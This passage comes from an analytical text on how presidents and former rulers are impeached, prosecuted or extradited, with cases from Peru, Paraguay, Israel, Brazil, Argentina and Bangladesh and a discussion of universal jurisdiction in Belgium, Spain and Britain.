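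Rousseff's removal shows that impeachment can be only loosely connected to guilt. Her allies called it a coup. Senators seem to have had doubts about the punishment, since too few voted to impose the usual eight-year ban from office. The Senate had been harsher on President Fernando Collor in 1992, convicting him by 76 votes to 3 and barring him from office even though he had already resigned. Two years later, the Supreme Court acquitted him of corruption for lack of evidence.

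Paraguay's Congress removed another president in November 2026. On 3 November the central bank took over the insolvent Ueno Bank and froze the savings of nearly three million customers. President Santiago Peña had held shares in the bank's parent company until April 2025, and he had appointed its former chief executive to run the central bank. Horacio Cartes, who led the ruling Colorado Party and had been Peña's main backer for years, endorsed impeachment. Peña offered to resign on 5 November, according to MercoPress' *Paraguay’s Santiago Peña tenders his resignation, but Congress presses ahead with impeachment* (2026).

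Resigning would have protected Peña. Elected former presidents of Paraguay become senators for life, and prosecutors cannot try a senator unless Congress lifts his immunity. A president whom the Senate convicts in an impeachment trial cannot take the seat. Members of Peña's own party therefore stayed away from the joint session that was to vote on his resignation, as ABC Color's *Perú hace votos por la paz social y respeto a la institucionalidad* (2026) reported. Without a quorum, Congress could not accept the resignation, so he was still president when all 78 deputies present voted to impeach him. The next day all 44 senators present removed him for poor performance, according to Correo's *Senado de Paraguay destituye a Santiago Peña como presidente*.

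Peña's party kept him in office for one more day so that he would be easier to prosecute afterwards. Pinochet had protected himself with a lifetime Senate seat, the same kind of seat at issue in Peña's case. Peña lost his party's support within about three days, and he had no votes left in the Senate by the time he answered to it. Prosecutors had announced proceedings against him but had not yet charged him.

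### Peru and the United States

Peru's Congress can remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase vague enough to cover almost anything. In October 2025 it removed Dina Boluarte on this ground, by 122 votes, over her failure to control organized crime. Miguel (2025), in *Perú suma su séptimo presidente desde 2016 tras la abrupta destitución*, notes that the right-wing parties that removed her had kept her in power until then and were thinking of the coming general election. Boluarte sued to annul the decision, but in June 2026 a court refused to suspend her removal while the case continued, according to Yaya (2026), in *Poder Judicial rechaza intento de Dina Boluarte de suspender su vacancia*.

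Nine people held the Peruvian presidency between 2016 and 2026, most recently Keiko Fujimori, who took office in July. Where removal is this easy, it becomes an ordinary way to change governments, and a president can be removed without answering for any particular act. In Ecuador in 1997, opponents of President Abdalá Bucaram lacked the two-thirds majority they needed to impeach him, so they declared him mentally incapable by 44 votes to 34. César Holguín, a Peruvian legislator, has proposed a bill to discourage legislators from voting for removal. Under the bill, removing a president for serious failings in government would also end the terms of senators and deputies and force a general election (Palomino, 2026, *César Holguín propone que en caso de vacancia presidencial también se cierre*).

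The American Senate, by contrast, has never convicted a president. Conviction needs a two-thirds majority, and in a system with two large parties the president's party nearly always has more than a third of the seats. In 1868 the Senate voted 35 to 19 to convict Andrew Johnson, one vote short of two-thirds. Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, when leaders of his own party told him that he had too few votes to survive. The Senate acquitted Bill Clinton in 1999, and Donald Trump in 2020 and again in 2021, after he had left office. Removing Trump in 2020 would have required the votes of many Republican senators, and one voted to convict.

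Peru's Congress removed Boluarte, who had no party of her own to protect her, while the US Senate acquitted Clinton and Trump, who each had the protection of a disciplined party. Evidence of wrongdoing explains little of the difference in outcomes.

### What the removed presidents had already lost

Approval ratings, seats in the legislature and the obedience of the armed forces are all visible before a removal or trial, so they can show whether these presidents had already lost power.

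Approval is the weakest of these measures. Congress kept Boluarte in office for months while her rating was in the low single digits, and she lost office when her allies began to think about their own elections. Unpopularity matters because it influences legislators, whose votes decide the outcome.

Seats are a better measure, but they did not predict Yoon's fall. On 2 December 2024 his party held 108 of the 300 seats in the Assembly, enough to block impeachment if its members voted together, and they had shown no sign of wanting to impeach him. His unpopularity and his minority in parliament made him vulnerable, but he lost his protection because he declared martial law the following night. Even then, about nine in ten of his party's members did not vote for impeachment. Under the constitution, eight defectors were enough to suspend him, and suspension removed his lawful command over the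 police who later arrested him.

Yoon's case therefore reverses the order of events that the claim assumes. A small defection started the process of holding him to account, and that process took away most of the power he had left. The constitution set the number of defectors required, so legal rules can matter as much as the ruler's strength. If it had required three-quarters of the legislature, a president with the same 36% of the seats would have been much safer.

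Some rulers punish defectors before they can act. In 1991, some legislators from Sri Lankan President Ranasinghe Premadasa's own party backed a motion to impeach him. He expelled them from the party, and under the constitution they lost their seats.

Whether the armed forces obey a president matters most when he refuses to accept a vote to remove him. On 7 December 2022, facing removal, President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced that he was dissolving Congress. The armed forces and the police refused to support him, Congress removed him within hours, and his bodyguards drove him to a police station. In 1992, Peru's President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress with the army's backing. Its members voted to remove him, but he stayed in office for eight more years. In 1993, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia dissolved parliament, which then voted to remove him, and he sent tanks against its building.

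Castillo and Fujimori attempted much the same thing under similar legal conditions. Fujimori succeeded and Castillo failed because the army backed only Fujimori. These cases support the claim that a legislature can remove a president who still has a great deal of power, but only if the army will not enforce his orders against it.

### Netanyahu on trial

The Israeli case is harder to reconcile with the claim because Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu controlled the government and had a parliamentary majority for much of his trial. The attorney general indicted him for bribery, fraud and breach of trust in 2019, and in 2020 he became the first serving Israeli prime minister to stand trial. His predecessor Ehud Olmert resigned in 2008 ahead of his own indictment and later went to prison (Benson, 2026, *Netanyahu agrees to mediation talks to end corruption trial*). Israeli law, however, lets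 a prime minister stay in office until a conviction is final.

In Case 4000, prosecutors allege that Netanyahu gave regulatory favours to the owner of the telecommunications company Bezeq in return for flattering coverage on its news website. Case 2000 concerns his talks with a newspaper publisher about weakening a rival paper in exchange for better coverage. In Case 1000, prosecutors accuse him of accepting luxury gifts from two wealthy businessmen. Netanyahu denies all the charges and calls them an attempted coup by police, prosecutors and political opponents.

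Netanyahu was politically weakened when the case began. He was leading a caretaker government after two inconclusive elections, and in January 2020 he withdrew a request for parliamentary immunity because he did not have the votes. The trial continued after he returned to office at the end of 2022 with a majority of 64 of the 120 seats. In August 2025 his cabinet voted to dismiss the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, whose office was prosecuting him, but the Supreme Court blocked the decision. She was still in her post in November 2026.

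Commanding a majority, a cabinet and an army is therefore not enough for a ruler to stop a trial if he cannot replace the prosecutors or judges. The claim that leaders are usually held to account only after they lose power still holds if "power" means power over prosecutors and judges. Before any trial, one can check for this power by asking whether the leader can dismiss the chief prosecutor.

Still, Netanyahu has been on trial for more than six years without a verdict. *Why judges want Netanyahu's bribery charge dropped in trial* (Bandel, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after his cross-examination on Case 4000 had ended, the judges told prosecutors that the prosecution still had difficulty proving bribery. On 25 November they went further and recommended dropping the bribery charge, reconsidering Case 2000 and finding an agreed way to conclude Case 1000. Judge Rivka Friedman-Feldman stressed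 that this was not a ruling but the judges' impressions so far, according to *Herzog renews offer to mediate talks on ending Netanyahu trial* (JNS, 2026). The judges may simply think the evidence is weak, in which case the trial is still an example of accountability, because a court does its job when it hears the case against a ruler, even if it doubts the charges.

Netanyahu has also tried to end the trial through a pardon, which he formally requested from President Isaac Herzog on 30 November 2025, arguing that the proceedings interfered with his ability to govern at a critical time. Donald Trump had already asked for one in a speech to the Israeli parliament and in a letter, and in March 2026 he called Herzog a "disgrace" for delaying, according to Ámbito's *Israel define el futuro de Netanyahu*. By 29 November 2026 Herzog had not granted the pardon. That day he offered to host talks on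 an agreement to end the trial, and Netanyahu's lawyers accepted, according to Berman's *Herzog invites Netanyahu, prosecution for talks on potential deal to end trial*. Prosecutors said they were ready to talk once they had studied the judges' remarks. Netanyahu did not intend to withdraw his pardon request, according to Israel National News' *Netanyahu will not withdraw pardon request*.

Netanyahu's position in these talks depends partly on whether he remains prime minister. His alliance won 53 seats in the October 2026 election, more than the bloc backing his rival Gadi Eisenkot, but only 46 members of the new parliament supported him for prime minister, by Ámbito's count, because seven he had counted as allies abandoned him. Herzog gave Eisenkot until 6 December to form a government and could extend the deadline by up to 14 days. Out of office, Netanyahu would lose leverage to avoid a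 possible prison sentence, according to Arab News' *Israeli president proposes negotiations to end Netanyahu trial*. His opponents are also promoting a bill that would allow a prime minister under indictment to be disqualified. None of this affects the International Criminal Court's separate warrant for his arrest.

Netanyahu's corruption trial went ahead while he was strong, but for three years he resisted a state commission of inquiry into the failures surrounding Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. On 4 December 2026, with Eisenkot close to forming a government, Netanyahu offered to accept a commission under a judge acceptable to both sides if Eisenkot shared power with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Eisenkot* (2026).

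## Fujimori and the trial of former rulers at home

Peru's Congress voted twice to remove Alberto Fujimori. In 1992 he ignored the vote with the army's backing. By the second vote, in November 2000, he had fled to Japan and no longer had anyone under his command. His successors wanted to try him, and Congress soon cleared the way for criminal charges, but Peru did not get custody of him for almost seven years. During that time his freedom depended on the countries where he was living.

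### The fall and the flight

Fujimori governed through Vladimiro Montesinos, an adviser who controlled the National Intelligence Service and had great influence over the army's high command. Montesinos paid legislators, judges and television owners for their support. He also filmed the payments, presumably so that the recipients could not turn on him. On 14 September 2000 a television channel broadcast a film of him handing cash to an opposition legislator, who had joined the president's party after the payment. Two days later Fujimori announced early elections, in which he would not stand, and promised to dissolve the intelligence service.

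His bloc in Congress shrank over the next two months, and in mid-November the opposition won the presidency of the chamber. Fujimori, who had just left for a summit in Brunei, flew on to Tokyo and resigned by fax. Congress refused the resignation and removed him for permanent moral incapacity, the ground on which it later removed Boluarte. Legislators in Paraguay also dismissed Peña while he was trying to resign.

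Fujimori's parents, Japanese immigrants, had registered his birth with the Japanese consulate, and Japan's government concluded that he was a Japanese national. Japanese law generally forbids the extradition of nationals unless a treaty allows it, and Japan had no extradition treaty with Peru. Peru formally requested his extradition in 2003 without success. Many countries have a similar rule, and they may also refuse a request if they consider the charge political. Former heads of state had normally avoided extradition even where a treaty existed, according to *Chileans Order Peru's Ex-Chief Home for Trial* (Romero, 2007).

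Fujimori gave up Japan's protection voluntarily. In November 2005 he flew to Chile, apparently to launch a political comeback in Peru, and police arrested him on an international warrant (Mail & Guardian, *Chile’s top court rules to extradite Fujimori*, 2007). He may have thought extradition was unlikely, since courts had rarely extradited former presidents.

### The ruling in Chile

As in other extradition cases, the judges in Chile had to decide whether Peru's evidence was strong enough to justify a trial, not whether the accused was guilty. On 11 July 2007 a Supreme Court judge, Orlando Álvarez, found that it was not, and refused all twelve of Peru's cases. Amnesty International's *Fujimori Case* (2007) called his decision "defective and mistaken".

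Peru appealed, and on 21 September five other Supreme Court judges reversed the decision. They approved seven cases, two about human rights abuses and five about corruption. According to The Irish Times' *Fujimori to be extradited from Chile*, they unanimously accepted the evidence about two massacres in the early 1990s. They reasoned that a president could be responsible for the killings through his control of the organization that carried them out, an idea the court in Lima later developed. Alberto Chaigneau, who announced the ruling, denied that Chile's government had pressured the judges, according to Upside Down World's *Chile Extradites Fujimori to Peru*.

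When it ordered Fujimori's extradition to Peru in 2007, Chile's Supreme Court became the first court anywhere to send a former head of state home to face trial for gross human rights abuses, according to Human Rights Watch's *Chilean Supreme Court Extradites Fujimori* (2007). Eight years earlier, Chile's government had been fighting Pinochet's extradition from Britain. Peru could try Fujimori only on the charges the Chilean judges had accepted, which is a usual condition of extradition.

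### Control through an organized apparatus of power

The Colina Group, a squad of army intelligence officers, carried out the two massacres. In November 1991 its members broke into a party in Barrios Altos, a poor district of Lima, and shot dead 15 people, including an eight-year-old boy. In July 1992 they abducted nine students and a professor from La Cantuta university and killed them. Fujimori's government was then at war with the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, and the squad believed its victims were insurgents.

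On 7 April 2009, after a sixteen-month trial, three Supreme Court judges unanimously convicted Fujimori of the 25 murders and of seriously injuring four survivors. They also convicted him of kidnapping a journalist, Gustavo Gorriti, and a businessman, Samuel Dyer. They sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and another panel of the court upheld the sentence that December. He had not been at either massacre, and prosecutors had no written order from him.

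The judges relied on a theory that the German jurist Claus Roxin proposed in 1963. Criminal law has long accepted that a person can commit a crime through someone else, for instance by deceiving or threatening that person. Roxin argued that a leader can also do so by controlling an organization. If one subordinate refuses to kill, another will, so the leader can count on the killing without knowing who will do it.

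Pérez-León Acevedo explains in *The Judgment Against Fujimori for Human Rights Violations* (2010) that the Peruvian judges applied several conditions. The organization must assign roles and keep working no matter who leaves. Its leader must have the authority to give orders, and the organization must operate outside the law. The people who carry out the crime must be replaceable, which Roxin compared to changing a cog in a machine. They must also be willing to obey an unlawful order. The judges found that Fujimori had built such an organization out of the state's intelligence services and that the Colina Group answered to it.

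This theory differs from superior responsibility, under which a commander is guilty because he failed to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes. The judges convicted Fujimori for what he had set in motion. Peruvian courts had already used the theory to convict Abimael Guzmán, the leader of the Shining Path, whom police had captured while Fujimori was president.

Some criminal lawyers reject the theory. They argue that a gunman who knows what he is doing is fully responsible for the murder, so nobody else can have committed it through him, and the leader is only an instigator. The label makes no difference to the sentence in Peru, where an instigator faces the same penalty as the killer, but it does affect what prosecutors have to prove. An instigator must have persuaded a particular person to commit a particular crime, which is very hard to show when a president acts through a chain of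 officers.

The condition that the killers be replaceable fits the Colina Group less well than it fits the guards of a large prison camp, because the squad was small and specially trained. But the army had other intelligence officers, and the president did not need any particular one.

### Proving the case without a written order

Peruvian law does not require a particular type of evidence to prove a fact, so the judges could infer an order from the circumstances. They used army manuals, one of which included killing insurgent leaders in its strategy, and an intelligence plan that had led to the creation of the Colina Group. They also had a speech in which the army's commander, General Nicolás Hermoza, praised the group after it had committed several crimes.

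Montesinos refused to testify, so the judges admitted statements he had made earlier to prosecutors, courts and Congress. They also admitted transcripts of his films, reasoning that the conversations were not private because they dealt with public business. They used the report of Peru's truth commission only as evidence of a general pattern of killings and disappearances. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states in the region, had already found that the killings could not have happened without orders from the highest levels of government, including the president. The Peruvian judges gave weight to that finding but decided for themselves whether Fujimori was guilty.

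Evidence connected Fujimori to the intelligence services, and the intelligence services to the squad. This strengthened the case against him because every president of Peru commands the armed forces, and it would be unjust to convict a president of any soldier's crime on that basis alone. The state had also protected the killers afterwards. In 1995 Congress, where his party had a majority, passed an amnesty for soldiers and police, which Fujimori signed. It freed squad members whom a military court had convicted over La Cantuta.

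The judges described the massacres as crimes against humanity because they were part of a systematic attack on civilians. But Peru's criminal code did not contain that crime when the squad killed its victims, so the judges convicted Fujimori of ordinary murder and serious injury. Peruvian politicians have since attacked the crimes against humanity classification because it allows courts to try killings that would otherwise be too old to prosecute.

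### The pardon and the release

By 2017 Fujimori's daughter Keiko led the largest party in Congress, which was trying to remove President Pedro Pablo Kuczynski. That December her brother Kenji and nine other members of the party abstained, and Kuczynski survived the vote. Three days later he pardoned their father on health grounds, and he denied that the pardon was in exchange for the abstentions.

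The Inter-American Court told Peru's courts to review the pardon, and in October 2018 a Supreme Court judge annulled it. Fujimori returned to prison in January 2019. The Constitutional Tribunal, a separate court that reviews whether laws and official acts are constitutional, restored the pardon in March 2022. The Inter-American Court objected again, but in December 2023 the Tribunal ordered his release and the government complied. He had served about 15 years in Peruvian prisons. He died on 11 September 2024, aged 86, two months after Keiko announced that he would run for president again.

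Fujimori's loss of power helped bring about his trial. In 2007, his party was too weak to stop it. By 2017, while he was still in prison, his family had regained power in Congress, and the party's votes could decide whether a president stayed in office. The judgment against him did not remain secure once his supporters had recovered some power.

### Peru's new amnesty

Keiko Fujimori became president on 28 July 2026, after winning the runoff by fewer than 50,000 votes, according to The New Indian Express' *Keiko Fujimori becomes Peru’s President, marking another conservative win in South America*. By then, Congress had passed several laws that make cases like her father's harder to bring. One, Law 32107, bars courts from treating acts before 2002 as crimes against humanity, so the ordinary time limits apply to them. The Constitutional Tribunal has upheld it, according to Infobae's *El TC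 ya tomó una decisión sobre la ley de amnistía* (2026). In July 2026 Congress also added crimes against humanity to the criminal code, with requirements that are not in the International Criminal Court's founding treaty. Human rights groups warned that this could help close old cases, as Yaya (2026) reported in *Congreso aprueba en segunda votación incorporar los delitos de lesa humanidad*.

Law 32419, which Boluarte signed in August 2025, goes further. According to *Peru Court Casts All Votes on Amnesty Law* (Martinez, 2026), it grants an amnesty to soldiers, police and members of village self-defence committees for acts between 1980 and 2000, and also covers convicts over 70. Its supporters say that some defendants have faced unresolved cases for decades and have a right to a trial within a reasonable time. Such delay is unjust to innocent officers, but an amnesty also frees guilty ones,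 and the state caused part of the delay with its 1995 amnesty. In 2001, after Fujimori's fall, the Inter-American Court ruled in the Barrios Altos case that Peru could not use that amnesty to block trials for grave abuses.

Peru's ombudsman asked the Constitutional Tribunal to strike down the new law, which takes the votes of five of its seven magistrates. The last two voted on 2 December 2026. Gustavo Gutiérrez Ticse, who had voted earlier, said that the ruling would appear before the end of the year, according to La República's *Ley de Amnistía* (2026). He would not confirm a rumour that only four magistrates had voted to strike down the law.

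Until now, judges who considered the law unconstitutional could refuse to apply it in their own cases. Gutiérrez Ticse has said they will lose this power if the Tribunal upholds the law, as La República's *Gustavo Gutiérrez Ticse anuncia que pronto se emitirá la sentencia* (2026) reported. Some judges may still refuse. In November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of soldiers for killings at Cayara in 1988, refusing to apply either the amnesty or Law 32107, although the Tribunal had already approved Law 32107. The judges reasoned that Peru's international obligations took priority, according to La República's *Caso Cayara* (2026).

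The amnesty would not obviously cover a former president, who is not a soldier or a police officer, but it could still protect one indirectly. Prosecutors built the case against Fujimori by starting with the squad and its officers. If no court may try the people who carried out a killing, prosecutors will find it much harder to prove who controlled them.

### Argentina's generals after a lost war

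Argentina's former rulers never went into exile, and the country tried them just two years after they gave up power. The armed forces had seized power in 1976, and the security services killed or "disappeared" thousands of people. In June 1982 Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands War. The discredited generals had to call elections, whereas Pinochet was able to negotiate the terms of his departure and keep command of an undefeated army. In September 1983 the generals decreed an amnesty for themselves, and the new Congress annulled it within three months.

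President Raúl Alfonsín then ordered the prosecution of nine members of the first three juntas. He let the military courts try them first, but those courts stalled and civilian judges took over. The trial began in April 1985, and the judges heard more than 800 witnesses. On 9 December they sentenced General Jorge Videla and Admiral Emilio Massera to life, gave three other defendants shorter terms and acquitted four. They used Roxin's theory, and the Peruvian judges later cited the case as a precedent. Argentina's Supreme Court rejected the theory on appeal but upheld the convictions.

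Comparing Argentina with Chile suggests that defeat mattered, since both armies had committed similar crimes but only Chile's, which was undefeated, prevented an early trial of its leader. An economic crisis had also weakened the Argentine generals, so defeat was not the only cause. Its effect did not last. Some officers mutinied at Easter 1987, and Congress passed a law that protected most lower-ranking officers. In 1990 President Carlos Menem pardoned the convicted commanders. The courts overturned these measures in the 2000s, when the army was no longer a threat. Videla died in prison in 2013, and the last of the nine defendants died in 2019.

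### Bolsonaro and the commanders who refused

Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil lost the 2022 election by less than two percentage points, and his party remained one of the strongest in Congress. After his defeat, thousands of supporters camped outside barracks and demanded that the army stop Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva from taking office (Miguel 2025, *Bolsonaro es condenado a 27 años y tres meses de cárcel*). Prosecutors said his conspiracy to stay in power had begun in June 2021. On 11 September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted him by four votes to one of attempting a coup and other crimes, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. The panel also convicted former military chiefs.

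The then commanders of the army and air force told investigators that Bolsonaro had shown them plans to overturn the election result and that they had refused to take part. Prosecutors said the navy commander had offered his support, and the panel convicted him. If all three had agreed, Bolsonaro might still have controlled the police who later arrested him. He kept his voters, his party and the support of the American government, which imposed tariffs on Brazil and sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the judge in charge of the case. But none of these supporters could order Brazilian soldiers to act or dismiss a Supreme Court judge.

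That court was clearly independent of Bolsonaro, but his lawyers had a serious complaint about its impartiality. Prosecutors alleged that the plotters had planned to kill Moraes as well as Lula, which made Moraes both a judge and a possible victim. In Pinochet's case, the Lords set aside a ruling because of a judge's much weaker connection to it. Luiz Fux, the dissenting judge, argued that the Supreme Court had no jurisdiction because Bolsonaro no longer held office. The other judges held that it could still try a former president for crimes connected with his term.

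Bolsonaro, who is 71, is serving his sentence at home because of poor health. In October 2026 his son Flávio lost the presidential runoff to Lula, and so will not have the power to pardon him. But Congress has passed a law, over Lula's veto, that could shorten the sentences of people convicted over the coup attempt. Moraes suspended its use in May until the full Supreme Court could rule on it. On 4 December he and three colleagues voted to uphold the law, two votes short of a majority, according to The Rio Times' *Four Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Law* (2026). Voting closes on 15 December, unless a judge asks for more time.

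The law's largest reductions exclude people who led or financed the crimes, so they probably would not help Bolsonaro. He could benefit from another provision, which stops courts from adding up the penalties for crimes committed in the same context. Even then, the court supervising his sentence would have to calculate any reduction.

### Hasina in India

Sheikh Hasina, prime minister of Bangladesh since 2009, fled to India on 5 August 2024 as protesters overthrew her government. Within a day she had lost her office, control of the police and her allies in the army. Her successors prosecuted her in the International Crimes Tribunal, a Bangladeshi court that her own government had revived to try people accused of atrocities in the 1971 war of independence. On 17 November 2025 the tribunal sentenced her to death in her absence for crimes against humanity during the crackdown on the protests.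 She and her supporters call it a "kangaroo court".

Bangladesh first asked India to return Hasina in December 2024, and the government that came to power after the February 2026 election has repeated the request. India has neither agreed nor refused. Under a 2013 treaty, it can reject a request that it considers politically motivated or not made in good faith, according to IANS's *Hasina’s announcement to return to Bangladesh revives debate on ICT trial* (2026). India was one of Hasina's closest partners while she was in power, and handing her over to face execution would be a warning to other friendly leaders. She was also convicted after a trial she did not attend, which gives India a respectable reason to hesitate.

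Shama Obaed Islam, Bangladesh's state minister for foreign affairs, said in October that extraditing Sheikh Hasina from India needed "political intent" as well as a legal process, according to PTI's *Bangladesh Seeks Sheikh Hasina's Extradition From India* (2026). Political intent also mattered in Fujimori's case. His legal position in Peru was much the same when he was in Japan as when he was in Chile, but the Japanese government protected him as a national, while in Chile independent judges examined the evidence. India says its courts are involved in Hasina's case but has given no date for a decision.

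In November Bangladesh's law minister said that Bangladesh had completed its part of the process, and India replied that it was still reviewing the request. Ajker Patrika's *Sheikh Hasina’s return plan separate from Bangladesh extradition request* reports that Hasina's spokesman has announced her voluntary return on 16 December, the anniversary of victory in the 1971 war, and has asked the government in Dhaka to send a plane. If she returns, Bangladesh will gain custody without a decision by India. The usual 30-day period for an appeal ended a year ago, so Bangladeshi judges would first have to decide whether to hear a late one.

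## Universal jurisdiction and the states that pushed back

Japan and India each received a request to send a former ruler home for trial. A host country can also try the ruler in its own courts if they have universal jurisdiction over his crimes, as Senegal did with Hissène Habré of Chad. Victims also used universal jurisdiction against Israeli, American and Chinese leaders. Those leaders' governments then pressured Belgium, Spain and Britain, which rewrote their laws.

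### The legal basis

Courts usually need some link to a crime before they can try it, such as a suspect or victim who is a citizen. States dropped that requirement for pirates more than two centuries ago, and after the Second World War some dropped it for genocide and war crimes. Langer (2011), in *The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction*, finds that the modern power to try crimes without such a link has its legal basis in treaties and custom. None of the treaties expressly creates this power, so national parliaments and judges have had to read it into them.

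The Convention against Torture has the most detailed rules. A member state must give its courts jurisdiction over any suspected torturer on its territory, even one accused of torturing foreigners abroad. The state must ensure that he stays and make a preliminary inquiry. If it does not extradite him, it must pass the case to its prosecutors, who decide on charges as they would for any other serious crime. They may drop the case for lack of evidence, but the government may not do nothing. India signed the Convention in 1997 but never ratified it, so the Convention does not impose this duty on India in Hasina's case.

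Universal jurisdiction has a custodial form, which requires the suspect to be present in the country, and a pure form, which does not. Under the pure form, a judge can investigate and issue an arrest warrant for someone who has never visited the country. Judges disagree about whether international law allows this. In the Yerodia case of 2002, the president of the International Court of Justice, Gilbert Guillaume, wrote that it does not, while three of his colleagues would have allowed it with safeguards. In 2003 Spain's Supreme Court refused by eight votes to seven to hear a genocide complaint against former rulers of Guatemala, partly because none of the suspects was known to be in Spain. Spain's Constitutional Court overturned that decision in 2005.

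After American troops captured Maduro, Bakare wrote in *What Maduro's abduction and Trump’s pressure on Nigeria reveal* that universal jurisdiction concerns "the reach of courts, not the reach of guns". A judge who issues a warrant under its pure form still has to wait for the suspect to travel or for another government to hand him over.

### Belgium, 2001 to 2003

Belgium's parliament unanimously passed a war crimes law in 1993. In 1999 it added genocide and crimes against humanity to the law and abolished immunity for officials. Victims could start an investigation by filing a complaint with a judge and joining the case as civil parties, and prosecutors could not stop them. The first trial under the law caused no diplomatic trouble. Rwanda's government had helped the investigators, and in June 2001 a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans of war crimes during the 1994 genocide.

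That same month, 23 Lebanese and Palestinian survivors filed a complaint against Israeli Prime Minister Ariel Sharon over the 1982 massacres in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. In February 2003 Belgium's Court of Cassation held that Sharon was immune while in office, but that a case could proceed even if the suspects were not in Belgium. Israel recalled its ambassador for more than three months.

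The United States had more leverage over Belgium. On 18 March 2003, two days before American forces invaded Iraq, seven Iraqis filed a complaint in Belgium over the 1991 bombing of a Baghdad shelter, which killed 403 people. The complaint named former president George H. W. Bush, Vice President Dick Cheney, Secretary of State Colin Powell and General Norman Schwarzkopf. Powell told Belgium that it was endangering its position as host of NATO's headquarters. In April the Belgian parliament restored immunity and let the government refer such cases to the suspect's own country.

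The amendment did not end the dispute. In May a new complaint named General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, and on 10 June a Brussels court let the case against Amos Yaron, an Israeli general from the 1982 war, continue. Two days later Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that the United States would not pay for NATO's new headquarters in Belgium, and might bar American officials from meetings there, unless Belgium repealed the law. Within days Prime Minister Guy Verhofstadt promised to do so. The law that replaced it in August limited universal jurisdiction mainly to suspects who had become Belgian citizens or residents since the crime, and it let only the federal prosecutor open such cases. In September the Court of Cassation ended the Sharon and Bush cases. It later did the same with complaints against Fidel Castro of Cuba and Paul Kagame of Rwanda.

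Belgium continued to prosecute Rwandans who had no government backing. Langer records that Belgian juries convicted two businessmen in 2005 and a former army major in 2007, and that a court convicted a militia leader in 2009.

### Spain, 2009 and 2014

Spain's 1985 law was even more open, because any Spanish citizen could bring a criminal case without being a victim. In January 2009 a judge in Madrid took up a complaint against seven Israeli officials over a 2002 air strike in Gaza that targeted a Hamas commander and also killed civilians. Israel's foreign minister objected, and her Spanish counterpart promised to limit the effects of the case as far as he could. In March a Spanish campaign group accused six former officials of the George W. Bush administration, including Attorney General Alberto Gonzales, of responsibility for torture at Guantánamo. The chief prosecutor at the court that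 heard such cases met an American diplomat, and Spain's attorney general then called the complaint "fraudulent". American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 record that a US senator and a senior embassy official warned the Spanish foreign ministry that prosecutions would have an enormous impact on relations between the countries.

Two further cases concerned alleged crimes in Tibet by Chinese leaders, among them the former president Jiang Zemin. In May 2009 the Chinese embassy demanded "immediate and effective measures" to end one of the cases and avoid damage to relations. The two main parties agreed on a new law that same month, and in June the lower house passed it by 329 votes to 9. From November, Spanish courts could hear such cases only if there was a suspect in Spain, a Spanish victim or some other relevant link.

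The older Tibet case survived because one of the people who brought it was a Spanish citizen. In February 2014 a judge asked Interpol to circulate arrest warrants for Jiang and other former leaders, and China's foreign ministry warned that good relations depended on how Spain handled the matter. Within weeks the governing Popular Party used its majority to pass a stricter law. The law now required the suspect in a case of genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes to be a Spanish citizen, a resident, or someone in Spain whom the government had refused to extradite. The court closed the Tibet case that June.

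### Britain, 2005 to 2011

In England and Wales, a trial for torture or war crimes committed abroad needed the attorney general's consent, but anyone could ask a magistrate for an arrest warrant without it. In September 2005 Doron Almog, a retired Israeli general, landed in London after a magistrate had issued a warrant for his arrest over the demolition of Palestinian homes in Gaza. He stayed on the plane, which the police did not board, and flew home. In December 2009 a court issued a warrant for Tzipi Livni, who had been Israel's foreign minister during the Gaza war of the previous winter. The court withdrew it after learning she was not in the country.

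Israel lobbied against the procedure after both incidents, and in November 2010 it suspended its regular strategic talks with Britain in protest. Since September 2011, the Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act has required the director of public prosecutions to consent before a magistrate can issue such a warrant. Livni visited London the next month. The Foreign Office certified that she was on a special mission, which carries its own immunity, and the director refused consent.

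The British change is easier to defend than the other two, although the government made it only after an ally objected. A magistrate hears only the applicant and needs far less evidence for an arrest than a jury needs for a conviction, so under the old procedure a visitor could be detained over a case that would never go to trial.

### What a defendant costs

Langer attributes these retreats to the political harm a case can do to the government of the country that brings it. Ministers gain some credit with human rights groups and with voters who care about abuses abroad, but they lose trade, military cooperation or goodwill if the suspect's own state retaliates. A government can therefore be expected to prefer suspects whom no state defends, and to rewrite the law if judges or victims can bring damaging cases without its consent.

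He tested this on every complaint he could find from 1961 to 2010. Of 1,051 suspects, 32 went to trial, and 24 of those were Rwandans, former Yugoslavs or people accused of Nazi crimes. Complaints named 55 Americans, 44 Chinese and 44 Israelis, and none of them stood trial. The five countries he studied closely also fit his argument. In Germany, where prosecutors can drop a case that would harm the national interest, courts opened proceedings only against suspects with little protection. In Belgium and Spain, where victims could go straight to a judge, proceedings covered a much wider range of suspects until the countries' parliaments narrowed it.

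Even a poor country can retaliate when another state prosecutes one of its officers. In 1999 France detained Ely Ould Dah, a Mauritanian officer on a training course, on suspicion of torture. Mauritania expelled French citizens doing civilian work there in place of military service, withdrew its own trainees from France and required visas of French visitors. After France's foreign minister warned the prosecutor about relations with Mauritania, a court released Ould Dah under restrictions, and he fled the next spring. In 2005 a French court sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison.

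Another explanation is that courts try the people they can catch. Langer rejects it because some suspects were present and never faced trial, while a few went on trial although they were absent when proceedings began. *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction* (Langer and Eason 2019), a later work, gives it more weight. Most of the people who stood trial were low-ranking, and many already lived in the country that tried them. The two explanations overlap, because people who lose a civil war often flee abroad, and the government that defeated them has no wish to protect them and may supply witnesses.

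### Habré in Dakar

Habré had no government to defend him, but he still avoided trial for almost 25 years. France and the United States had armed him in the 1980s against Libya. He settled in Dakar with money from the Chadian treasury and made friends among Senegal's politicians and religious leaders. A Chadian commission estimated in 1992 that his government had killed 40,000 people.

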